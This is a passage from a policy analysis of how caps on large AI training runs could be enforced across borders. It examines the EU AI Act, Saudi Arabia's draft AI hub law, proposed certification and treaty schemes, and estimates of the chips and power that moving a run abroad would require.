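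The Act's early notice partly addresses this objection, because the Commission may learn about a training run before it starts. The prospect of a sales ban could also discourage training, since investors are less likely to fund a model the developer can't sell. It would work best on a company that depends on selling each new model, and would do little to deter a government or a developer that wanted a powerful model mainly to speed up its own research.

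Developers could also sell the benefits of a large model without selling the model itself. Suppose the Canadian company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in Johor, kept it private, and used it to teach a smaller model that it sold in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not count the compute used to train the "parent" model in this kind of distillation. It generally has to count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but that could be a small fraction of 10^27 FLOP.

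The Commission could designate the smaller model because of its abilities, or argue that the parent was essential to the product and therefore also on the market. A cap enforced through sales would need a clearer rule that counted the parent's training. EU regulators would then have to learn about a training run in Malaysia from a developer with a strong reason to hide it, because the operator that had the records would have no obligations to them under the Act.

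## Proposed agreements with host countries

An agreement with the host state could impose reporting duties on data center operators that the EU AI Act does not. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would let another country's law govern a data center there. Researchers have proposed two more ambitious arrangements: a trading system that excludes countries with weak AI regulation, and a treaty that would subject nearly every large group of AI chips to inspection. No government has put any of these three proposals into effect.

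### Foreign law on Saudi soil

In April 2025 the Saudi communications and technology regulator, CST, invited comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which it hoped would attract investment in data centers and AI. The draft is mainly about which country has authority over the data in a data center. It mentions AI only in its title, as the lawyer Nick O'Connell notes in *KSA*.

The proposed agreements build on the "data embassy", a data center that stands in one country under the legal control of another. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first one to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Saudi Arabia's proposal would extend the idea from governments to companies. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three types of hub, each of which can be a whole data center or a clearly separated part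 of one.

| Hub | Who uses it | Whose law governs | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, exclusively | The two states settle this, along with immunities for staff and premises | Both states |
| Extended | Foreign operators whose compliance their government guarantees | The foreign country's | Both states |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved service provider | That of the country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, if the provider designates it | The provider and the Saudi authorities |

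Suppose an American developer rents chips in a virtual hub near Riyadh for a run above a US training cap, and the provider has designated American law. US courts and agencies would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the customer's content, including the software and data it processes in the hub, which plausibly covers a training run. The law firm Al Tamimi (2025) reads the draft as giving the foreign authorities powers to oversee, investigate and enforce. The US government could therefore order the provider to stop the run, and Saudi law would support the order. In Abu Dhabi, the US government has to base its authority on a company's nationality or the chips' origin.

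Someone at the data center would still have to carry out the order. The provider would have a reason to comply because it needs Saudi approval to run the hub. The Council of Ministers would choose a "Competent Authority" to administer the law, and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that this could be CST or the Saudi data authority, or another body.

A developer could easily avoid its home country's training cap under these agreements. It could sign the contract through an Irish subsidiary, which would let the provider designate Irish law, which includes the EU AI Act but no training cap. Or it could rent in an ordinary Saudi data center outside any hub. The hubs would help a government with a cap only if its law required its developers to use them when training abroad. An extended hub would work better for this than a virtual one, because the two states would negotiate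 its terms and could include a duty to report large training runs.

The hubs could also shelter a training run that other countries wanted to stop. Enforcing a cap on training requires inspections, but a data embassy is designed to keep the host's officials out. If a foreign government trained a frontier model in a private hub, the hub's immunities could exclude Saudi inspectors, and Saudi Arabia could do little to help a third country that asked.

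For virtual hubs, the draft gives Saudi Arabia the right to act if processing a customer's content could harm the kingdom "or any other state". The Saudi government could use that clause to stop a dangerous training run at another government's request, but it would decide for itself what counted as harmful.

Saudi Arabia is offering the hubs for commercial reasons. Foreign customers would get a legal system they already know, and a Pinsent Masons lawyer suggested that the EU's data and AI laws could apply in a hub without a complex procedure. Turning away customers with very large training runs would work against Saudi Arabia's commercial aim, so a foreign government that wanted help with a cap might have to offer something in return, as the United States did with chips in the Gulf.

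Customers may worry that Saudi Arabia will end an arrangement, which its Council of Ministers could do to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. The draft provides a transition period of at least 120 days for virtual hubs, while the treaties for private and extended hubs would set their own. On paper, American law would govern the developer's training for four months after a break, long enough for a 90-day run. After that, the chips would still be near Riyadh and subject only to Saudi law.

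Saudi Arabia's consultation on its draft Global AI Hub Law closed on May 14, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub*. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted.

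### Certifying countries instead of companies

The Saudi draft would bring in a foreign regulator without changing Saudi Arabia's own regulation of AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that host states regulate training themselves. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws met international minimum standards and whose regulators could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

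The proposal leaves the standards open but sketches a licensing system. Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, and companies that trained on a large scale would also need a company licence. Data centers with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would need a licence too, which would matter most for offshore rentals. Licensed operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and projects, and report customers that trained frontier models. Trager and colleagues expect these reports to help regulators notice developers that split their work among several operators.

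The two example thresholds fit together badly. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A data center just below the licensing threshold could therefore train a model above the other threshold every month, and its operator would not have to report it. (The numbers are only illustrations, and the proposal suggests that measuring a data center's total speed might work better than counting chips.)

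Malaysia, which does not collect the names of end users, would need a new statute to qualify. It might not need a large new agency, because the organization would offer to monitor companies for states that lacked the staff. Malaysia would keep the power to punish violations. Inspectors from an international body would also damage its reputation for neutrality less than inspectors from BIS would.

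The main reason for a host to join would be trade. The United States has already threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules. Under this proposal, however, many countries would apply the same published standard, and a host could restore its access by changing its laws. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their aims, but that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

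Members might be tempted to keep buying from an uncertified country while others bore the cost of stopping. To discourage this, the proposal includes an option to make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement, which normally requires governments to organise, would then happen unless they organised to avoid it.

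The scope of the import ban is much less clear. AI now helps to write software, design parts and schedule deliveries in so many industries that a literal ban could apply to washing machines. Customs officers could not enforce such a ban, and few governments would want them to. A narrower ban on AI services and on products that contain a model would be more practical, but it would be a weaker threat to a country like Malaysia, because most of Malaysia's exports would be unaffected.

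The proposal does not cover military and intelligence projects under a state's direct authority. Trager and colleagues limited it to civilian AI because they thought governments could agree on that sooner, and because private companies were doing most of the frontier work. A certified host could still train a frontier model for its own army, or claim that a foreign customer's run was part of such a project.

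### What aviation and banking show

Trager and colleagues base the scheme partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country does not meet ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies. Airlines can therefore lose some of their most valuable routes if their government neglects its inspectors.

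ICAO also helps countries that want to improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff. A host with many data centers and few specialists would probably need similar help.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, is in some ways a closer match. Banks have to know who their customers are, as compute providers would under a cap, and money launderers look for the country where banks check the least. FATF has 40 recommendations for national laws, and it also assesses whether each country achieves 11 practical outcomes, because a good law can go unenforced. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

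ICAO and FATF both have encouraging records, but these don't prove much about the method. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must account for a lot of that, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which is decent evidence that countries will change their laws to satisfy an outside assessor. But as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell whether criminals now launder less money. It might be easier to check whether a cap on very large training runs is working, since running 30,000 chips requires a building and a substantial power supply.

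Refusing a foreign model would be harder than refusing a foreign aircraft. An airliner has to land at an airport, where the authorities know its origin. A model trained in an uncertified country can reach users over the internet or inside another company's product, with no visible sign of where it was trained. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to deal with software.

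The great powers also agree more about aviation than about AI. None of them wants aircraft to crash, but each may want its own AI developers to stay ahead. Trager and colleagues raise this problem and are unsure whether the new organization should belong to the UN. They suggest reserving seats on its board for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, and would accept starting with a smaller group of countries.

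They discuss at greater length the objection that inspectors would learn how the best models are made and the knowledge would spread to rivals. They answer that each government would inspect its own companies, while the international body would mostly inspect governments. They think the remaining danger is significant but should not be overstated, and they point out that the IAEA persuaded states to share intelligence by limiting which staff could see it.

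When a company trains at home, its own government can inspect it and protect its secrets. If an American developer trains in Johor, the local inspector works for Malaysia or for an international organization, so the developer can no longer rely on its own government to keep its secrets safe. One solution would be for the operator to report only the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours they ran, which is roughly the information needed to enforce a cap on total compute.

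### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit trying to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In November 2025, four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The treaty proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

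| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

A coalition body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but these limits are still far stricter than anything in current law. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP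 today to match what would have taken 3 × 10^24 when the draft appeared. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second. A single rack of 72 Blackwell chips exceeds the threshold, so each of INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta would have needed supervision.

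The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. A cluster of that size, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The table below compares that cluster size with other thresholds, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of peak speed.

| Threshold | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's declared facilities | 16 | 5 years |
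| US remote access rule | 758 | 39 days |
| Trager and colleagues' data center licence | 1,000 | 29 days |

### Chips that are already abroad

Under MIRI's draft, each member would be responsible for the clusters in its jurisdiction, no matter who owned or rented them. Each member would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they were, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely. Members would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips within or between countries.

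If the cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance were running in Johor, Malaysia would have to declare it. China would have to stop ByteDance from training above the limits there, because members are also responsible for companies under their jurisdiction. If the UAE joined, it would likewise be responsible for a data center in Abu Dhabi used by an American developer, and the United States would be responsible for the developer. The developer could no longer avoid the limits by choosing a host country that had none of its own.

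The 120-day schedule is a weakness because the ban on large training runs would presumably apply from the first day, but inspectors might arrive months later. In that time, a cluster the size of ByteDance's could perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 370 times the maximum for one run. Scher and colleagues consider a faster schedule for the largest sites, with 10 days for those above 100,000 H100s and another 30 for those above 10,000. They warn that staging the process could give states more opportunities to hide smaller clusters. They think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

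Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. The coalition could also slow the connections between chips, which would hamper training more than ordinary inference. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

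For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the coalition's staff could examine all the code and data. This would expose secrets, which Trager and colleagues try to avoid. Scher and colleagues accept that drawback, along with the loss of the American lead in AI. An American company would find it hard to accept inspectors from China. A host state might mind less, since the secrets would belong to its tenants.

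A host country that joined the coalition could keep much of its data center business, because operators could still run existing models for their customers. It would lose the tenants that wanted to train frontier models. Members would normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Malaysia would also find it easier to join a treaty led by both Washington and Beijing than an American rule aimed at Chinese customers. But only the United States and China would at first sit on the governing council, each with a veto, so Malaysia would admit inspectors under rules it had no vote on.

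Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to such a treaty. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they propose a staged version that begins with sharing information and building trust. This is a reason to have a text ready, but it gives a host state little reason to plan for the treaty now.

### If a country with many chips refuses

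If a country with 100,000 H100s refused to take part, other countries' hub laws would not affect it, because a hub binds only those who choose to use it.

Under certification, a host country that refused to join would lose access to new chips and to members' markets for AI products. The system could probably survive the refusal of a small, rich host, because members would give up little by not trading with it. The refusal of a large market would be harder to survive. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow, and the members might be left with a weaker agreement or none. If that state were the United States, the remaining members would also lose control over most of the chip supply.

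MIRI's draft agreement would deny non-members AI chips and the machines for making them, and would require authorization for sales of other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent AI chips inside member countries, where inspectors could see how the chips were used, though Scher and colleagues say members could ban this too.

None of these measures would stop the 100,000 chips already installed. At 40% of peak speed, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and 10^26 in a month. Scher and colleagues would therefore let members go beyond economic sanctions to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. This could presumably include cyberattacks or military strikes, and other members would have to help or at least not interfere.

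How much one country's refusal matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If the members wanted to reduce the world's total training, they could tolerate this country's refusal, because its chips could perform only about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the members' cap removed 10^28 FLOP of training a year, at most about 12% of it could move to this country, even if its chips did nothing else.

MIRI's proposed treaty aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so one determined outsider could defeat it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and a good reputation, yet India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues say that one superintelligence built outside MIRI's treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, a treaty as successful as the nuclear one would fail.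 The group estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A member could also leave the treaty and restart its own data centers. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that good inspections and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough. Inspectors could report a breach quickly, but the other members would then have perhaps a month to stop a run of 10^26 FLOP. The draft allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely. The paper cites an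 estimate that robust controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop. Companies would then have to fit them to the chips already running in places like Johor and Abu Dhabi.

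## What a developer would have to move if the United States capped training

No country limits the size of training runs, so nobody has seen how American developers would respond to a cap. But there are decent figures for how many chips a large run needs, where the world's chips are, and who owns them. Suppose that in 2027 Congress banned training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and no other country did.

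### Where the chips are and who owns them

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) is the first attempt to map the world's rentable AI chips. Its October 2023 census covers the Nvidia chips that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered in each of their 187 regions. A region is a group of connected data centers, and customers choose which region runs their work. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the best training chip, were American, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. None of the UAE's three regions offered any of the chips in the census. Malaysia's only region had the V100, from 2017.

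Johor and Abu Dhabi have changed a great deal since then. The census also counted regions rather than chips, and it left out Google's own TPU chips. Later estimates measure computing power. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The best source on ownership is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which combines chip sales with company accounts and analysts' estimates.

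| Measure | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 | 22 | 79, including 27 in China |
| Cloud regions with H100s, October 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| Advanced AI clusters by location, May 2025 | almost three quarters | just over a quarter |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70%, held by five companies | under 30%, including just over 5% in China |

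The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, mostly in TPUs. The true American share is higher than 70%, because the remainder includes smaller US companies such as CoreWeave and xAI. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The total has grown quickly since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count from July 2026 of more than 60 very large sites, three of them in China. All the sites together have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of around 44 million. That is consistent with the ownership figures, which imply about 20 million at the end of 2025, and with Emberson's estimate in *Global AI computing capacity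 is doubling every 7 months*.

If three quarters of the 44 million H100 equivalents are in the United States, about 11 million are elsewhere. At the 54% share that Richardson and colleagues used, about 20 million are. Either way, a lot of computing power is already outside the United States, although most of it presumably has customers.

### Chips and power for one run

With the chips at 40% of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs:

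10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 H100s

The cluster's 29,000 chips would draw about 41 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of servers and cooling. That rate is close to the one for xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025 among the 500 AI supercomputers studied in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Colossus used 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Its hardware cost $7 billion. At the same price per chip, 29,000 chips would cost about $1 billion.

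Renting the chips for 100 days would be much cheaper. The run takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $210 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A leading developer spending at that rate could pay for the run abroad with about 2% of one quarter's bill.

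The number of chips is also small beside the world's supply, at about one fifteen-hundredth of the 44 million. King's upper bound for the compute that cloud companies could rent out is about 9 million H100 equivalents, some 300 times what the developer would need. If the developer used Nvidia's newer B200s, it would need about 11,700 chips, fewer than the 15,000 that Tencent arranged to use in Japan.

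American developers have far more than this planned abroad. Stargate UAE and xAI's planned site in Saudi Arabia would together have 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.1 million H100s, or 36 of these runs at once. Little of that capacity is likely to be running yet. More may follow, since Silicon Valley is exploring whether to move some of its compute demand offshore, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*.

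### Why cheaper training makes it easier to move

Many of the most advanced models now fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

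backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, a developer rewards a model for good answers, and the compute it takes is easy to overlook in outside estimates.

Congress would have to set the cap well below 10^26 operations to stop systems like most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But a lower cap is easier to avoid by training abroad, because a developer can exceed it with a smaller cluster. A high cap would be harder to avoid, since few foreign sites could house the runs it prohibits, but it would not restrict most models.

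Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10^26. He considers 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a bigger model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. These are guesses, and the same disclosure led him to halve his estimate of the cluster behind some earlier Claude models, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. His figures still help show how the task grows with the size of the run. The table assumes 100 days at 40% of peak speed, with 16-bit arithmetic.

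| Training run | H100s | Power with H100s | B200s for the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 1,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | 11,700 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 88,000 | 123 megawatts | 35,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 439,000 | 614 megawatts | 176,000 |

The smallest of these runs would fit in part of an ordinary data center. The cluster Aolani planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would be just large enough for a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run would need a site bigger than almost any outside the United States, and its developer would have trouble hiding it.

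Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 H100s to train today would take about 4,900 in a year and 810 in two years. Those 810 H100s would draw little more than one megawatt and would be barely above the 758 at which the US remote access rule applies. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the developer would need 3,250 H100s after two years.

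Developers normally use such savings to train better models, so the largest runs keep growing. But a government trying to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would have to lower its cap every year, and each cut would leave more foreign data centers big enough to exceed it. backslashN concludes that Anthropic's figures are bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Nesov's answer, which seems right, is that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take, and nobody outside the companies has a good estimate.

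One response would be to limit pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers pause at agreed levels of it. A limit on loss would not become looser as training methods improved, and a developer that accepted it would have to observe it in Abu Dhabi as well as in Virginia. It would be much harder to check, however, because a data center operator can count chip-hours but cannot measure a customer's loss without access to the customer's model and test data. Loss also does not capture any abilities the model gains from reinforcement learning.

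### What else would have to move

Before a large training run, a developer trains many smaller models to test its ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in AI abilities. If a cap applied to each run separately, nearly all of these experiments could legally stay in the United States, and only the final run would have to leave.

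A cap on a developer's total training would be much harder to avoid. If experiments took five times as many chips as the 10^26 run, the developer would need about 175,000 H100s abroad, drawing some 245 megawatts, which is more than Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The government would need to know how each company divides its compute between research, large runs and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such information, and the company has released a first set of its own figures.

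Few employees would need to move for a single run, since engineers can manage it remotely. But if the cap applied to American developers wherever they train, the company would have to become foreign to escape it, probably with a foreign parent and foreign managers. Many of its researchers would have to leave California or join a different employer, particularly if Congress also barred Americans from working on such a run for anyone. Some would refuse to move, and a developer that lost its best researchers might gain little from being free to train larger models.

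Moving the training software could also take work. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon, which both design AI chips. A developer that had written its training software for Google's TPUs would have to adapt it to Nvidia chips before using most foreign-owned clouds. That might take an experienced team months, but it would not prevent the move.

Security would be a bigger worry. Valuable weights would be stored at the foreign site for most of the run. Besides theft, Brookings warns of sabotage and covert manipulation of AI systems. It considers frontier data centers new in how much value they concentrate in one building and how quickly losing access to it could set a country back. The danger also depends on who operates the site. In a foreign region of an American cloud, the developer can keep the supplier and most of the security practices it already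 trusts. It would need time to inspect a foreign-owned cloud before trusting it.

Whether the developer needs a new data center depends on the size of the training run. For 41 megawatts, it could rent an existing hall if one were free or pay another tenant to leave, but 600 megawatts would probably require a new site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of data centers in different countries and found that how long a site takes to start operating mattered most. The United States and the UAE ranked highest, largely because big projects move fastest there. If war delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth. Germany had the longest timelines and ranked last.

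Much of Europe could not host the largest training runs soon. According to the same paper, all the major AI data centers publicly reported there appear to have less combined computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Italy, South Korea and Australia had no large AI cluster known to be operating.

Developers abroad would also need chips, but not necessarily new ones. IFP, a US think tank, found that earlier generations of chips had stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. If the United States blocked chip sales to a host country on the day the cap took effect, developers could keep using the country's newest clusters for years.

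### Four ways to word the cap

Three hypothetical developers that had planned large training runs in Virginia would now look elsewhere. The first, an American company, would rent from Amazon in Ireland. The second, also American, would rent from Core42, an Emirati cloud company, in Abu Dhabi. The third, a French company, would move its run home to a French-owned cloud near Paris. Congress could apply the cap to data centers in the United States, to American cloud companies everywhere, to American developers everywhere, or to all advanced chips made with US technology. In the table, "yes" means that US law would apply to the run abroad, whether or not it could be enforced.

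| Developer and provider | US sites | US providers | US developers | US-technology chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, Amazon in Ireland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American developer, Core42 in Abu Dhabi | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| French developer, French cloud near Paris | No | No | No | Yes |

A cap on training at US sites would be the easiest kind to avoid. Cloud customers already choose the region where their work runs, so a developer could move its training to Ireland, for example, and keep its supplier and perhaps even its contract. A supplier such as Amazon would have a strong incentive to help, because it would otherwise lose the business.

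Applying the cap to American providers would stop that. It would also cover the French company if it rented from Amazon in Ireland. Congress could cover most of the world's AI compute by regulating only a few companies, which already measure what their customers use. The law would have to define "provider" carefully. At Stargate UAE, for instance, a rule for server owners might cover different companies than a rule for operators. American cloud companies would complain, with some justification, that the law sent their customers to foreign competitors.

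A cap on American developers would also apply in Abu Dhabi if it covered their foreign subsidiaries, but it would not restrict the French company. If Americans had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and the French did not, American developers would have a strong argument for repealing the cap.

Only the wording based on chips covers all three. It would also be the hardest to defend abroad, because Washington would be telling a French company what it may compute in France. Washington's main threat would be to withhold future chips, as it is under the current export rules. For the two American developers, this method would be needlessly roundabout, since Congress can give them orders directly.

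A sensible law would probably cover American developers and American providers, and reserve conditions on chips for foreign companies and anyone who tried to hide a training run. Enforcement against the French company would still be weak if France objected. A ban on American sales of models trained above the cap would put some pressure on the company, as long as it wanted American customers.

### Why displacement could be small

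With that wording, most of the companies now training at the frontier in the United States would have no legal way to move. They are large, well-known businesses with American staff and investors. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, all American, so to hide a training run it would have to find a new supplier and lie to its current ones. Executives who might risk a fine for the company would probably be less willing to risk prison.

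Under a cap, a developer could still use its clusters at home to serve customers, run experiments or train several models just below the limit. Kaplan's figures suggest that models below 10^26 can be very good, so the developer might reasonably decide that the extra ability from a larger run was not worth the trouble of going abroad.

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. A developer moving specifically to avoid American law would face larger problems than these, and foreign operators would know that Washington might retaliate by withholding their next chips.

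Capacity abroad also limits displacement because, if foreign clusters are already full, a newcomer has to outbid another user. If an American developer takes over 29,000 H100s in Sweden that a Swedish company would have used for its own training, the American run moves abroad but total training there does not increase. The displacement fraction (training that the cap adds abroad, as a share of what it removes at home) is therefore zero for that run.

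### Why displacement could be large

Developers could get around the shortage by moving work between countries. Many foreign data centers are used to answer queries, and some of that work could run in the United States on chips freed by the cap. A company with clusters in Virginia and Abu Dhabi could serve more of its customers from Virginia and train in Abu Dhabi, without adding chips or buildings. Some users would wait slightly longer for answers, and data laws would prevent some work from moving. Still, 29,000 H100s is a small enough number that a large cloud company could probably free them this way within weeks.

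This is easiest under a cap on US sites, because one American cloud company could arrange both halves of the exchange. It is harder if the cap covers American providers, although two companies could still make a similar deal.

Lokshin's cost estimates also support the case for large displacement. If computing costs differ by no more than 20% between countries, moving a $210 million run would add at most about $42 million to the compute bill. A developer that expected its next model to earn billions would readily pay that. The finding that trust matters more than cheap power is bad news for poor countries that hope to export compute, but it matters less to an American developer choosing between Ireland, Japan and the UAE, which all have established relationships with American technology companies.

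American limits on data center construction are adding to the foreign supply, though they have nothing to do with capping training. Brookings describes bipartisan bills in some states to stop new data centers, and some governors' plans to tax their energy use. It also notes that the United States still supplies new sites with power faster than most countries, partly because developers there are quicker to build private power plants beside their data centers. If an American moratorium sends data centers abroad, an AI developer will have more places to move later, and its staff will already know how to work there.

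Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening one year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay at least double US electricity prices to avoid the delay. A developer willing to pay that much to open a data center on time might also pay more to avoid delaying a model, if it thought a rival would otherwise release one first. The record of Chinese developers suggests that companies will go to some trouble to rent compute abroad when it is legal.

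If a developer could not find a large enough cluster, it could split the training run across distant sites, though the slower connections between them would make the run somewhat less efficient.

A cap would probably displace less training if it bound American developers than if it bound only American sites. The effect of a cap on cloud providers is the hardest to predict. It would leave American developers free to use foreign-owned clouds, but these have well under 30% of the world's AI compute, some of it in China. Much would depend on how quickly companies like G42 could buy chips and learn to run very large clusters.

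### Three illustrations

Suppose the cap removes 5 × 10^27 FLOP of training from the United States in a year. That is about three runs of the size Nesov expects from Anthropic next, plus a few smaller ones, and would occupy about 400,000 H100s all year. In the table below, the shares that move are invented to illustrate how the cap's wording could change the result.

| Cap applies to | Assumed response | Displacement fraction | Training added abroad | Net reduction |
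|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sites | Developers move 60% of the work | 0.6 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| US sites and US providers everywhere | Developers move 25% to foreign-owned clouds | 0.25 | 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.75 × 10^27 FLOP |
| US sites, providers and developers, with conditions on chips abroad | Foreign developers move half of their work, and American ones hide 3% of theirs | 0.08 | 0.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

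The last row assumes that foreign companies were responsible for 10% of the training that the cap removed. Half of that is 5% of the total, and the hidden American runs add another 2.7%.

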